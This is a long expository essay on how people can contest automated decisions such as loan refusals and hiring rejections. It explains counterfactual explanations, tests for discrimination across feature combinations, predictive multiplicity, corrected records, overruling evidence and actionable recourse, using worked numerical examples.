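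The relevant counterfactual is that Behm would have got an interview if he had scored better on the test. If it is false, he can hardly complain that the test kept him from getting the job. If it is true, it supports his complaint, but Huang and Grote point out that he still has to show that he scored badly because of his disorder and that the disorder has little or no bearing on how well he would do the work.

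The model contains neither of these facts. Behm's record in earlier jobs is evidence that he can perform well. Another applicant with the same test score might have done badly in earlier jobs because of poor mental health, and would have a much weaker case. The same counterfactual can therefore give one person grounds to contest and another person none. The employer usually doesn't know enough about either applicant to tell which one has grounds.

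Behm also had help from his father, a lawyer. Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position whose fathers were not lawyers would never have complained. They would have had the same evidence without seeing what it meant.

Other counterfactuals need less support. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" refers to race, which employers generally may not consider, and Huang and Grote think it might be enough on its own to contest the decision. It may still not meet the overturn standard. Wachter and colleagues note that the influence of a protected attribute does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because some circumstances may justify using it.

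In the loan example, the applicant would have got the loan if they had been 25. If the law where they live bars lenders from using age in this way, they have a ground to contest the refusal that is independent of the false default.

Many models do not take race as an input, so nobody can compute what they would have decided about a person of another race simply by changing an entry. They may still use a proxy for race, such as a postcode in a segregated city. A rejected applicant might learn that a different postcode would have led to an interview, but would then, like Behm, have to show that the postcode is a proxy for race.

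### What a change of race shows

Wachter and colleagues use a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, to predict law students' first-year marks. Race is one of its inputs, so the network is an example of what counterfactuals can reveal about race. Fairness researchers often use its training data because models trained on it tend to be biased against black students.

For each of five students, Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to change for the predicted mark to be average, which on their scale is 0. The data record race as 0 for white and 1 for black. At first the search treated race as an ordinary number and returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −1.0. They therefore ran it twice for each student, once with race fixed as white and once as black, and kept the nearer result. With the distance based on the median absolute deviation, they obtained these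 counterfactuals:

| Student | Recorded race | Earlier grades | Exam score | Predicted mark | What would make the prediction average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 3.1 | 39.0 | 0.17 | Exam score of 34.0 |
| 2 | White | 3.7 | 48.0 | 0.54 | Exam score of 32.4 |
| 3 | Black | 3.3 | 28.0 | −0.77 | Exam score of 33.5, and white |
| 4 | Black | 2.4 | 28.5 | −0.83 | Exam score of 35.8, and white |
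| 5 | White | 2.7 | 18.3 | −0.57 | Exam score of 34.9 |

Students 1 and 2 started above average, so their counterfactuals lower the exam score. Only the two black students' counterfactuals change race.

Wachter and colleagues conclude that if the nearest counterfactual changes someone's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. This follows because every change adds to the distance they measure. If race made no difference to student 3's prediction, one could keep the new exam score, change race back to black, and get the same prediction at a smaller distance. The nearest counterfactual therefore never includes a change that makes no difference to the prediction. A search can miss the nearest counterfactual, but one can check the result by restoring the original race and running the model again. If the prediction is no longer average, race made a difference.

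For a complaint, though, it matters what depended on race. The counterfactuals also raise the two black students' exam scores, by 5.5 and 7.3 points, so a change of race alone would probably not have brought either student's prediction up to average. A law school that admitted only students with an average prediction or better would probably have refused both even if they had been white. Race lowered their predictions but may not have decided the outcome. To make their complaint more precise, the students could ask what exam score would have given them an average prediction with their race unchanged. The difference between that score and the 33.5 or 35.8 in the table is how many extra points they need because they are black.

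However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. The three white students' counterfactuals leave race unchanged, even though they come from the same network. Of the three, Student 5 was well below average, but changing race would presumably have made the prediction worse.

A counterfactual explanation can leave out even a change that would help, because another change is nearer. The two loan banks use the same scoring rule, but the one with customers of all ages would report only age, while the one whose customers are nearly all in their twenties would report only income. An applicant to the second bank would be wrong to conclude from the letter that age had played no part.

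One person's counterfactual also proves little about how a model treats a group. Huang and Grote note that a model can treat groups similarly overall and still discriminate against an individual, and that a single bad case does not prove that the model disadvantages the whole group.

### Why the nearest counterfactual is not enough

In an example from Huang and Grote, a model rejects a job applicant called Kenji. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The extra year is the smallest change by the chosen measure, so an employer that reports only the nearest counterfactual will tell him about the experience but not about his race.

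Huang and Grote argue that Kenji may rely on the counterfactual about race anyway, because they doubt that anyone can sensibly define the "smallest" change. A more basic reason is that the size of a change has no bearing on whether the employer was allowed to consider the feature. Under their rule, a counterfactual that is not the nearest still matters for contesting a decision if the changed feature is inadmissible and the decision depends on it robustly enough to justify a review. They do not specify what counts as "robustly". A sensible test would be to vary Kenji's other details slightly and see whether changing his race still reverses the decision, since a trained model can give an odd result at a single point.

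Huang and Grote hold that an applicant has grounds to contest a rejection if a different race would have reversed it, with everything else the same, even if race was not the main reason. A notice that lists only the most important reasons could therefore be accurate and still leave out the fact the applicant most needs.

Checking inadmissible features one at a time is not enough either. Suppose a black woman asks why a model did not select her for an interview. The model would still have rejected her if only her race or only her sex had been different, but it would have selected a white man with the same record. Huang and Grote think this combined counterfactual is sufficient grounds to contest the decision as discriminatory.

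This can happen under a simple rule. Say an interview requires 6 points and she has 4, and the model adds 1 point for being white and 1 for being male. Changing only her race or only her sex brings her to 5, and changing both brings her to 6. It can also happen if a model favours white men but not white women or black men.

To rule out discrimination on the recorded features, someone has to test every combination. With $k$ yes-or-no features, each can either change or stay the same, which gives $2^k$ combinations. One of these changes nothing, so the number of altered applications to test is

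$$2^k - 1.$$

Two features with two possible values each give 3 alternatives to a person's own combination, five such features give 31, and ten give 1,023. Features with more possible values give more alternatives. If a form records race in five categories and sex in two, there are $5 \times 2 - 1 = 9$.

If each inadmissible feature has one value that can only help, as in the points example, it is enough to test a single case with every such feature set to its helpful value. If that does not reverse the decision, no smaller set of those changes will. Trained models are not guaranteed to have this property, so checking every combination is safer.

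Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are more demanding than they look, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inadmissible features. A decision-maker's computer can usually run 31 altered applications quickly, so when the list of inadmissible features is short, the number needed is a weak excuse for not checking. The number matters more if applicants query the model themselves, as Huang and Grote propose, because unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information.

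### A pattern that does not fit the person

A decision can also be wrong when every feature behind it is admissible. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts the risk of chronic fatigue from people's lifestyle and basic health history. It rates Yaojun, a vegan, as high risk, and would not have if he had not been vegan. This pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia, which makes people tired. But Yaojun has thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, and Huang and Grote explain that people with it tend to have too much iron rather than too little.

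Yaojun can contest his prediction without disputing the model's general accuracy. If the model is right about 95% of people, he needs a reason to think he is among the other 5%, and the counterfactual helps by identifying the pattern behind his prediction. Similarly, in lending, a short time in a job may be a sign of an unstable income, but not if the bank's records show a new job only because the applicant's employer changed its name.

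However, the counterfactual only helps someone who already knows a good deal. Yaojun has to know about iron in vegan diets, the link between iron and anaemia, and the effects of thalassemia. The hospital also has to give him the counterfactual about diet rather than another true one. To choose it on purpose, the hospital would have to know where the model goes wrong, and if that were easy to find out, the hospital would already have fixed the model.

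Thalassemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so Yaojun may be at high risk for a different reason. He has shown that the pattern is a bad basis for a prediction about him, but not that the prediction is false. A doctor should look at his case again, which is all the review standard requires. Reversing the prediction would take medical evidence about Yaojun himself. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue more generally in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that counterfactuals can reveal an error near a person's case but do not give sufficient grounds to overturn the decision.

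### Wrong data

Huang and Grote's last case is closest to the loan example. Aisha applies for a mortgage, and the bank's automated system refuses her because the debt-to-income ratio on file is too high. That ratio is wrong. Someone may have mistyped a figure, the data may be out of date, or the bank may have used the wrong formula.

The right counterfactual would let Aisha discover the error. If the bank told her that a ratio below 40% would have been enough, and she worked out that hers was 30%, she would know something was wrong. But the bank doesn't know which entry is mistaken, so it can't choose that counterfactual deliberately. If it told her that a larger deposit would have got her approved, she would learn nothing about the mistake.

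Huang and Grote recommend a simpler method, in which the bank shows Aisha her record, asks her to check it, corrects any errors and runs the application again. They say this guarantees that any error will be found, but that depends on what the bank shows her. If she sees only her income and her debts, and both are right, she won't discover that the bank used a wrong formula. The record has to include the figures that the bank calculated from her data, as well as the data themselves.

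Vredenburgh gives the example of an algorithm that the Australian government used to detect overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. Many people on benefits have seasonal or irregular work, so the algorithm credited them with income in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing, and issued many mistaken debt notices. Because the yearly figure could be correct, neither checking it nor a counterfactual about it would have revealed the error, but a counterfactual about income in a particular fortnight would have. In practice, public campaigns explained the general method of calculation, and people could then correct mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own notice.

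Showing people their record works well for a mortgage application with a few dozen entries. It works less well for huge files, which is why Wachter and colleagues proposed using counterfactuals to show people which entries to check. The decision-maker can easily combine the two methods by giving the person the whole record and marking the entries that would have changed the decision if they had been different.

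For this purpose there is even an argument for starting with the nearest counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues suggest treating errors in different features as independent and assuming that they follow a Laplace distribution, in which small errors are common and the probability falls exponentially as errors get larger. Write $x$ for the recorded values and $x'$ for what the true values might be, and suppose that the typical error in each feature is proportional to its median absolute deviation. Leaving out constants, the probability of recording $x$ when the truth is $x'$ is then

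$$p(x \mid x') \;\propto\; \prod_k \exp\!\left(-\frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}\right) = e^{-d(x,\,x')}$$

Small errors in a person's recorded data are more probable than large ones. So if every set of true values is equally likely beforehand, the nearest counterfactual describes the most likely error that could have kept the person from getting the decision they wanted.

The assumption about the size of errors is weak. The median absolute deviation measures how much people differ, not how often a bank misrecords them. At the bank with customers of all ages, the nearest counterfactual was being 25, yet banks seldom get a date of birth wrong by two years. They can much more easily attach another person's default to a customer's file. To look for errors, the bank should weight each feature by how often, and how badly, it misrecords that feature. Removing the default would then probably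 be the nearest counterfactual, and the bank would tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan without the default. The applicant, who never defaulted, would know at once which entry to challenge.

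## Grounds to contest: what it takes to overturn a decision

The applicant can challenge the false default and may get the refusal reviewed, which is all that Huang and Grote require for contestability. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what it takes to get a decision reversed. They argue that counterfactual explanations are not enough, even when combined with sound common sense, and propose three other kinds of evidence that can suffice.

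### When a refusal is wrong

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay and to refuse people who won't. By that aim, a refusal is wrong about the person if they would have repaid the loan. The bank can't know this in advance, so it estimates each applicant's probability of repaying from their features and approves those above a threshold, which reflects how much risk it accepts. Write $p(x)$ for the true probability that someone with features $x$ repays, and $\tau$ for the threshold. The correct decision on the features is then

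$$d(x) = \begin{cases}\text{approve} & \text{if } p(x) > \tau\\ \text{refuse} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A refusal is wrong on the features if $p(x)$ is above $\tau$ when $x$ holds the applicant's true features. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision that is wrong on the features "epistemically contestable" and one that is wrong about the person "normatively contestable".

A decision can be right given the applicant's features but wrong about the applicant, or the reverse. Suppose a bank requires a 90% chance of repayment, and 85% of people with the applicant's features repay. Refusing them all is right given their features, but wrong about the 85 in every 100 who would have repaid. Conversely, refusing someone whose features give a 95% chance of repayment is wrong given those features, but right about that person if they would have lost their job and defaulted.

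The bank doesn't know $p(x)$ either. It has a model's estimate and a record that may contain mistakes, and an error in either can make the decision wrong given the features.

A much weaker complaint is that the model decides wrongly for some case within a chosen distance of the applicant's. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision "somewhere contestable". An even weaker complaint is that the model's estimate for a nearby case is off without affecting any decision, for instance 97% when the true figure is 93%. Almost every model makes errors somewhere, so an error in a nearby case is no reason to reverse a decision that may itself be correct.

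These definitions hold the bank to its own aim and threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank that sees it has broken its own rule should be willing to correct the mistake.

### What a near-identical application proves

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant and reports a counterfactual that differs only trivially from their application. The applicant may object that two people so alike should get the same decision. If that is true, the model is wrong about exactly one of them, because it approves one and refuses the other. The comparison doesn't show whether the mistake is the refusal or the approval in the counterfactual.

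Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary world in which applicants have a single feature $x$ between 0 and 1, which equals their probability of repaying. The model approves applicants when its estimate of that probability is above 0.5. Its estimate is $2x$ when $x$ is below 0.5 and $2-2x$ otherwise, so it wrongly falls as $x$ rises above 0.5. Their counterexample is an applicant at 0.20, whom the model correctly rejects with an estimate of 0.40. A close counterfactual is 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52 and the model wrongly approves (they use 0.25, where the estimate only equals the threshold). An applicant at 0.80 also gets an estimate of 0.40, but this rejection is wrong, and the model correctly approves the close counterfactual at 0.74.

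| Feature | Model's estimate | Model's decision | True probability | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | 0.20 | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | 0.26 | Refuse |
| 0.74 | 0.52 | Approve | 0.74 | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Refuse | 0.80 | Approve |

The model gives the applicants at 0.20 and 0.80 the same estimate, 0.40, and in each case it gives someone 0.06 away an estimate of 0.52. The two applicants therefore have the same evidence, but the refusal is correct at 0.20 and wrong at 0.80.

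It is also hard to establish that two similar people should get the same decision. A lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old, because only the older one has the legal capacity to borrow. Any rule with a threshold treats some nearly identical people differently. The bank in the loan example refuses the applicant at an income of £39,999 and approves them at £40,000. If similar people always had to get the same decision, everyone would have to get the same decision, because any two incomes can be connected by steps of £1. The applicant therefore has to show that the correct threshold does not fall between these two particular cases, which requires knowing who actually repays.

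Freiesleben and colleagues found a real conflict of this kind in a set of 1,000 German credit records, 700 of them good risks and 300 bad. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, and looked for the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. The tree had refused that applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382.

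Oddly, asking to borrow slightly more would have helped the applicant. The tree got only 68% of the test cases right, while approving everyone would have got 70% right. The counterfactual is a good reason to stop using this tree, but it is not evidence that the applicant would have repaid.

### LIME and Anchors

Two other popular explanation methods have similar limits. LIME tries many slightly altered versions of an application and fits a straight-line formula to the model's estimates for them. For the applicant who asked for 1,344, the formula gave the loan amount a positive weight of 0.0614, so asking for more tended to raise the estimate. Suppose that asking for more never actually makes repayment more likely. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that some of the model's estimates for similar applications must then be wrong, provided LIME varies the features independently and its formula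 fits the model closely.

"Closely" means that the formula's average squared error is smaller than the variance of the loan amount's contribution to the formula. If the model's estimates were all correct, they would never rise with the loan amount. A flat line is the closest that a never-rising curve can come to a rising line, and its average squared error equals that variance. So if the formula's error is smaller, some of the estimates must be wrong.

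Even so, every nearby decision can be correct. In the imaginary world, the model's estimate for an applicant at 0.60 is 0.80. That estimate falls as the feature increases, when it should rise. But the model correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of this applicant.

Anchors looks for a short rule, called an anchor, where nearly all nearby cases that satisfy it get the same decision. In the German data, a simpler tree refused all 83 training applicants who had a low code for their current account and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. Freiesleben and colleagues compared this rule with a rule of thumb that people who want such a long loan should get it if their savings code is 3 or more. Ten applicants satisfied both rules, so if the rule of thumb is correct, the tree was wrong about all ten. In general, the model must be wrong about someone nearby if the share of nearby cases that satisfy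 both rules exceeds the share of exceptions to the anchor.

A rule of thumb can do more than this last result suggests. If a correct rule covers an applicant, it settles their case, because someone who meets its conditions for approval and is refused has shown that the refusal is wrong given their features. Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample avoids this only because the rule doesn't cover its applicant. But an applicant whom the rule does cover doesn't need Anchors, because the rule, their record and the refusal are enough to make the argument.

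### Equally good models that disagree

The first kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally accurate models give the same person different decisions. Some choices in training are arbitrary, such as the random numbers training starts from. If a bank retrains its model with different random numbers, the new model may perform equally well overall but decide some cases differently. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set. Huang and Grote use a similar term, the Rashomon problem, for the many true counterfactuals of a single model.

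Suppose the bank trains ten such models, and three approve the applicant while seven refuse. If approval is correct, seven models are wrong. If refusal is correct, three are wrong. Either way, at least three in ten are wrong about this applicant. In general, if a share $a$ of the models that the bank's training process could produce would approve, then

$$P(\text{a randomly drawn model is wrong}) \;\ge\; \min(a,\, 1-a).$$

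With three approvals in ten, the estimated lower bound is 0.3.

The 30% probability concerns which model the bank happens to draw, not whether this particular refusal is wrong. If refusal is correct, the model that refused is certainly right, whatever the other models do. Giving a probability that this refusal is wrong requires a further assumption, such as that the share of models that approve equals the probability that approval is correct.

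The bound is also a poor measure of the strength of a complaint. It can never exceed 0.5, and it ignores whether the bank's model is in the majority. If nine of the ten models approve and the bank used the tenth, the bound is only 0.1, although the applicant has a much better case than before. The applicant would do better to cite the share of equally good models that reach the opposite decision from the bank's, which is 0.9 here and 0.3 in the original example.

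The theorem assumes that the applicant's record is correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer its own model. The bank must also draw the models without regard to the applicant, or it could choose ones that agree with its decision. A small set of models tends to understate the disagreement. If the possible models are evenly split, two of them will agree half the time, so the estimated bound averages 0.25 instead of 0.5. Agreement doesn't prove that a decision is right, because models trained on the same faulty data can all make the same mistake.

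Equally good models can disagree because the applicant is a borderline case, with every estimate just above or just below the threshold. They can also disagree because their estimates are far apart, which suggests that the data and the bank's background knowledge don't settle this applicant's case, and someone should look at the file. If three in ten models would have decided differently, that seems enough for a review, but hardly enough to reverse a decision that most of the models would also have made.

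### A corrected record

The wrongly recorded default is the clearest ground for reversal. If the applicant proves that they never defaulted, the bank can remove the entry and run the application again. The score rises from 4 to 7 and the model approves. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the model decides correctly when it has the right data, the original refusal was wrong given the applicant's true features.

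An applicant who contests a refusal by correcting their record relies on the model's new approval. If they also argue from predictive multiplicity, showing that equally good models disagree about their corrected record, they weaken the case that this approval is correct. But the bank can't credibly object, because if it denies that its model is reliable, it has no basis for using it to refuse other people. The applicant can argue that the bank should judge them by the rule it applies to everyone else, using accurate facts. This argument is strong even if the rule is mediocre, though it doesn't prove that they will repay.

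Correcting an error doesn't always change the decision. With an income of £20,000, the same applicant would score 5 without the default, and the bank would still refuse, although the entry would need correcting.

### Facts the model never had

A model uses only the features it was built to use, while a person deciding the same case can consider new information. A professor who suspects a student of cheating can look at handwritten notes, early drafts or the document's version history. Freiesleben and colleagues call new information "overruling evidence" if it would change the correct decision. A loan applicant might show ten years of on-time rent payments. Yaojun's thalassemia could also be overruling evidence if the hospital's model doesn't include it.

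A decision can be correct on the features the model had and incorrect once such evidence is added. Showing this is usually the closest anyone can get to showing that a decision is wrong about the person. Even that may not be possible, because all the evidence might count against an applicant who will later win the lottery and repay the loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of total evidence, which they trace to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Under this principle, people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They offer a proof that using extra features does not, on average, increase the number of decisions a bank gets wrong about the person, provided the bank knows the true probabilities.

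This is guaranteed to hold for the number of wrong decisions only if the threshold is 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and there are two equally large groups of applicants. Everyone in the first group repays, and 88% of the second group do. A bank that can't tell the groups apart expects 94% of applicants to repay, approves everyone, and is wrong about 6 people in 100. A bank that can tell them apart refuses the second group and is wrong about 44 people in 100, all of whom would have repaid.

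The extra information is still useful to the bank. A threshold of 0.9 makes sense if a bad loan costs nine times as much as a missed good one. The six bad loans then cost 54 units, and the 44 missed good ones cost 44. The principle therefore holds if we weight mistakes by their cost to the bank, but more evidence can still lead the bank to refuse more people who would have repaid.

Applicants will also tend to submit only the facts that help them. Since the principle covers all the available evidence, the bank may reasonably ask for the rest. The bank may have no data on how repayment depends on the new fact, so the applicant has to explain why it matters and a staff member has to judge whether it does. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation. They think decision-makers should be most open to it when the model predicts poorly or its prediction for the person is very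 uncertain.

### Why a counterfactual about race can be enough

Huang and Grote think a counterfactual about race may be enough to contest a rejection. This seems to conflict with the argument that counterfactuals reveal only nearby errors, but much of the conflict comes from different standards of proof. Huang and Grote require only a serious possibility of error. If two near-identical applications should get the same decision and the model treats them differently, one of the decisions must be wrong, and it may be the applicant's. That possibility seems serious enough to justify a second look, so a result that counts against reversing the decision can still support reviewing it.

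The other difference is what counts as wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues set ethical grounds aside because researchers on fairness already discuss them widely. In their account, the correct decision depends on the true probabilities, which may reflect past discrimination. If race helps to predict the outcome that the employer cares about, a model that uses race might make no mistakes on the features. A counterfactual about race would then give no grounds to contest the decision under their definitions. They acknowledge that their standard is problematic where society's biases have shaped the data, and they accept that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds.

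In the earlier example, a model rejected Kenji but would have accepted him if he had been white. He can contest this as discrimination because the employer treated him worse for his race, which is wrong whether or not he would have been good at the job. The counterfactual doesn't establish that the model misjudged him, since it may have misjudged his imaginary white counterpart instead.

The employer could remove the difference in treatment by treating Kenji as it treats white applicants or by treating white applicants as it treats him, but only the first would get him the job. A new model that doesn't use race as an input might still reject him. The counterfactual could therefore be enough to set the rejection aside and require a new decision, but not enough to have him hired.

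Huang and Grote treat contestation as adversarial, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues leave adversarial cases to future work and assume that the decision-maker wants to correct its mistakes. That assumption is plausible for a bank that would profit from lending to a reliable applicant, but less so for an employer that is content to use race in its decisions. Kenji would need an external law or norm to bind such an employer.

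### Queries and case workers

Huang and Grote, like Freiesleben and colleagues, want people to be able to ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Kyle Behm could then have tested whether a better personality score, or a different race, would have got him an interview. If he couldn't ask his own questions, the employer could choose which counterfactuals to show him, and he might learn only that a PhD would have helped.

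The number of queries a person needs depends on their complaint. An applicant who knows that an entry is wrong needs only one query, using the corrected record. Someone testing for discrimination may need one for every combination of the inadmissible features other than their own. No fixed number is enough for someone who suspects that a pattern doesn't fit them, because they have to guess which feature is responsible. Huang and Grote suggest starting with the most plausible guesses or spreading the queries across different kinds of features, such as demographic and financial ones.

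Queries can't supply all the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. They show what one model would decide, so the bank would still have to train the other models and report how many disagree. People also can't query a model about a fact it doesn't take as input, so the bank also needs a way for them to submit such facts and someone to read them.

People may not know what to ask either. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows their own life but not which details are relevant. A good doctor asks the right questions, and Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge could do the same for decision subjects. A case worker who learned about Behm's diagnosis and his good record in earlier jobs might have suggested a query about the personality test. Someone who had handled earlier complaints about the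 hospital's model might have known to ask Yaojun about his medical history.

*The Right to Explanation* also called for free experts. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, defended a right to explanation on the basis of trust. According to CPO Magazine, their proposals included a "data interpreter" to mediate between the public and opaque systems. A case worker employed by the bank would share the bank's incentive not to find mistakes, so an independent service would be safer, though it would need funding.

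Some evidence suggests that decision-makers won't look for problems on their own. In Chan's *Preference for Explanations* (2025), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions of default. Harvard D3 reports that how often participants avoided explanations depended on their incentives. That difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information, which suggests that they were avoiding what an explanation might reveal about discrimination and their own pursuit of profit. If bank staff behave similarly, it would be unwise to rely on them to discover that a refusal depended on race.

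### Whether this asks too much

Critics object that a right to explanation would be too burdensome and would hold computers to a standard that nobody applies to people. Taylor argues that it would require far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced, and an overhaul of banking, medicine, education and government. She grants that this difficulty is not itself an objection, but thinks it means the case for the right must be very strong. She would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the rich.

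Karlan and Kugelberg also see no good reason to demand more justification of automated decisions than of similar policies based on social or natural science. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to an explanation. According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo (2025) doubt that laypeople have the statistical and subject knowledge to use explanations. They prefer that independent institutions establish that a model is safe, as they do for medicines.

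A newer form of the objection is that explanations would make the decisions themselves worse. In the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz discuss decisions whose criteria nobody can fix in advance, such as open-ended judgements about what makes a good candidate. They argue that requiring true, independently checkable reasons for these decisions conflicts with accuracy, whether a person or an AI makes them. On their argument, people's interest in standing up for themselves can't support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may require detailed explanations in particular cases.

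*The Right to Explanation* answers the objection about cost by asking only for general rules and reasons, not a full account tailored to each person. Vredenburgh notes that British guidance on workplace discipline already expects employers to have clear rules and record their reasons. Since explaining an algorithm can cost less than explaining a human decision, she thinks algorithms should meet at least the same standard. Huang and Grote add that the critics' alternatives give individuals no role, though they don't settle how much cost is acceptable.

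Outcomes and safety checks are poor substitutes when one person's record is wrong. A bank could have excellent accuracy and fairness figures and still refuse the loan applicant because of someone else's default. Karlan and Kugelberg could fairly reply that the applicant needs only a copy of the record to correct this, not an explanation. But that reply supports using the kinds of evidence Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, most of which are not explanations in the usual sense.

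The costs also differ a good deal. Showing people their records and running a few altered applications is cheap. Training ten models instead of one costs more, but the bank can use the same ten for every applicant. Reading additional evidence takes staff time in each case. A human bank manager could always do this too, so the comparison with people supports this demand. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that if a decision-maker can't afford to support people who contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate them at all.

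Buijsman (2026) takes a related position in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. He recommends avoiding uses of AI that largely replace human decision-making and leave people only to check the outputs. An opaque system could still support someone who makes the decision and can explain it. At a bank that worked this way, a person could read the earlier lender's letter and approve the loan.

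## Recourse: from a changed feature to something a person can do

If the applicant never discovers the false default, or can't persuade the bank to remove it, they may still get a loan later through recourse. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) counts as recourse only changes to actionable features, such as income, not to features like age or marital status.

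Advice about recourse has to meet two conditions that an explanation of a past decision does not. The person must be able to make the change, and making it must lead to approval. A counterfactual can be true and still fail the second condition, because it assumes that every other feature stays the same. Someone who changes jobs or waits for a birthday usually can't hold the rest constant.

### Searching only among possible actions

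Ustun and colleagues deal with linear classifiers. Like the bank's points system, these models give each feature a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Write $x$ for the person's recorded features, $a$ for an action (a list of changes to those features), and $A(x)$ for the set of actions open to that person. The aim is to find the cheapest action that brings approval:

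$$\min_{a}\;\mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=\text{approve},\quad a\in A(x)$$

This resembles the search for the nearest counterfactual, except that $A(x)$ leaves out changes that nobody could make. It allows only a zero change to an immutable feature. Some features can change in only one direction. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but can't lose one. Others can take only whole-number values, so a person with five credit cards can cut them to three but not to half a card.

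One lists the values that each actionable feature could take and gives the problem to an integer-programming solver, which finds the best combination of discrete options. In the experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second either to find the easiest action or to prove that none existed. An ordinary counterfactual search can't prove that no action exists. If it returns only a change of age, the person still doesn't know whether a higher income would have worked.

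The solver can also produce a list of alternatives, which Ustun and colleagues call a flipset. After each answer, it rules out the combination of features it just used and solves the problem again. A credit model that refused one person would have approved them if their most recent card payment had been $790 instead of $0, or if they had had a zero balance in four of the last six months instead of one.

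For these lists, the cost of a change depends on how many people are already above the old and new values. If $Q$ is the share of people at or below a given value, raising a feature from $x_j$ to $x_j+a_j$ costs

$$\log\frac{1-Q(x_j)}{1-Q(x_j+a_j)}$$

Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves the share of people with higher incomes, from 10% to 5%, and gets a difficulty score of log 2. Moving from the 50th to the 55th only reduces that share from 50% to 45%, and gets less than a sixth of that score. The formula therefore treats a further rise as harder for someone already near the top. By default it treats a given percentile change as equally hard for every feature, though an expert can adjust this.

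### People with no way to approval

If people can change every feature to any value, and the model approves at least one person, everyone has recourse. When some features are immutable, a person may have no recourse, depending on how far the other features can change. In the loan example, a 23-year-old with three genuine defaults and one year in the job needs an income of £70,000 to be approved. If that person can't realistically earn more than £50,000, they have no recourse, even though the points system would approve them at £70,000.

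Ustun and colleagues measured how ordinary choices in building a model affect recourse. They trained a series of models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, increasing a penalty that made the models use fewer features. The penalty had little effect on accuracy, but while the models with small penalties gave everyone a way to get approved, those with larger penalties left some people without one. Among people who had recourse, the median person had to move at least one feature by 20 percentiles under the smallest penalty and by 39 under the largest.

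They traced the lack of recourse to a feature recording whether the person had ever defaulted on a loan. If a lender recorded recent defaults instead, people could regain access to credit by avoiding new ones. The bank in the loan example could make the same change, which would help someone with an old default more than any letter could.

Recourse also depends on whose data the lender used to train its model. Another experiment compared a model trained on 112,500 people with one trained on the same people except those under 35. Both were set to approve 10% of applicants. To get approval, the median young adult had to move some feature by at least 14 percentiles under the first model and at least 66 under the second.

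### A new job that leads to another refusal

Barocas and colleagues found that advice based on counterfactuals makes four hidden assumptions: that a changed feature corresponds to an action, that changes to different features can be compared by scaling them to the spread of the training data, that the rest of a person's life doesn't matter, and that the model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes.

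The loan example shows how the assumption about actions can fail. The bank truthfully tells the applicant that an income of £40,000 would have been enough. The applicant finds a new job at £40,000 and applies again. But changing jobs has reset their time in the job to zero, so they score 5 points and the bank refuses them again.

Suppose the applicant has just turned 23. The table gives the points for several things they could actually do.

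| Action | Income | Default | Years in job | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a raise to £40,000 in the present job | 8 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Move to a new job at £40,000 | 8 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Move to a new job at £45,000 | 9 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Move to a new job at £40,000 and wait a year | 8 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Stay a year and get a raise to £35,000 | 7 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Stay two years at the same pay | 6 | −3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

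If the applicant moves to a new job, they lose one point and need another £5,000 of income or another year to recover it. Waiting works better than the counterfactuals imply, because after two years in the same job the applicant will also be 25. The applicant can never match the counterfactual "three years in the job, with everything else the same", because they can't spend two more years in a job and still be 23.

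Barocas and colleagues make the same point with a borrower who can either find a better-paid job or wait for a raise. The better-paid job may not be enough, because the borrower's time in the job starts again. A raise smaller than the letter specifies may be enough, because time in the job grows while the borrower waits. The borrower may not know that the lender considers time in the job. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that their lists have the same weakness, since the lists leave out features that a person might change without realising that they matter. They suggest telling people which other features must stay as they are, or recommending slightly more than the minimum change to leave a margin.

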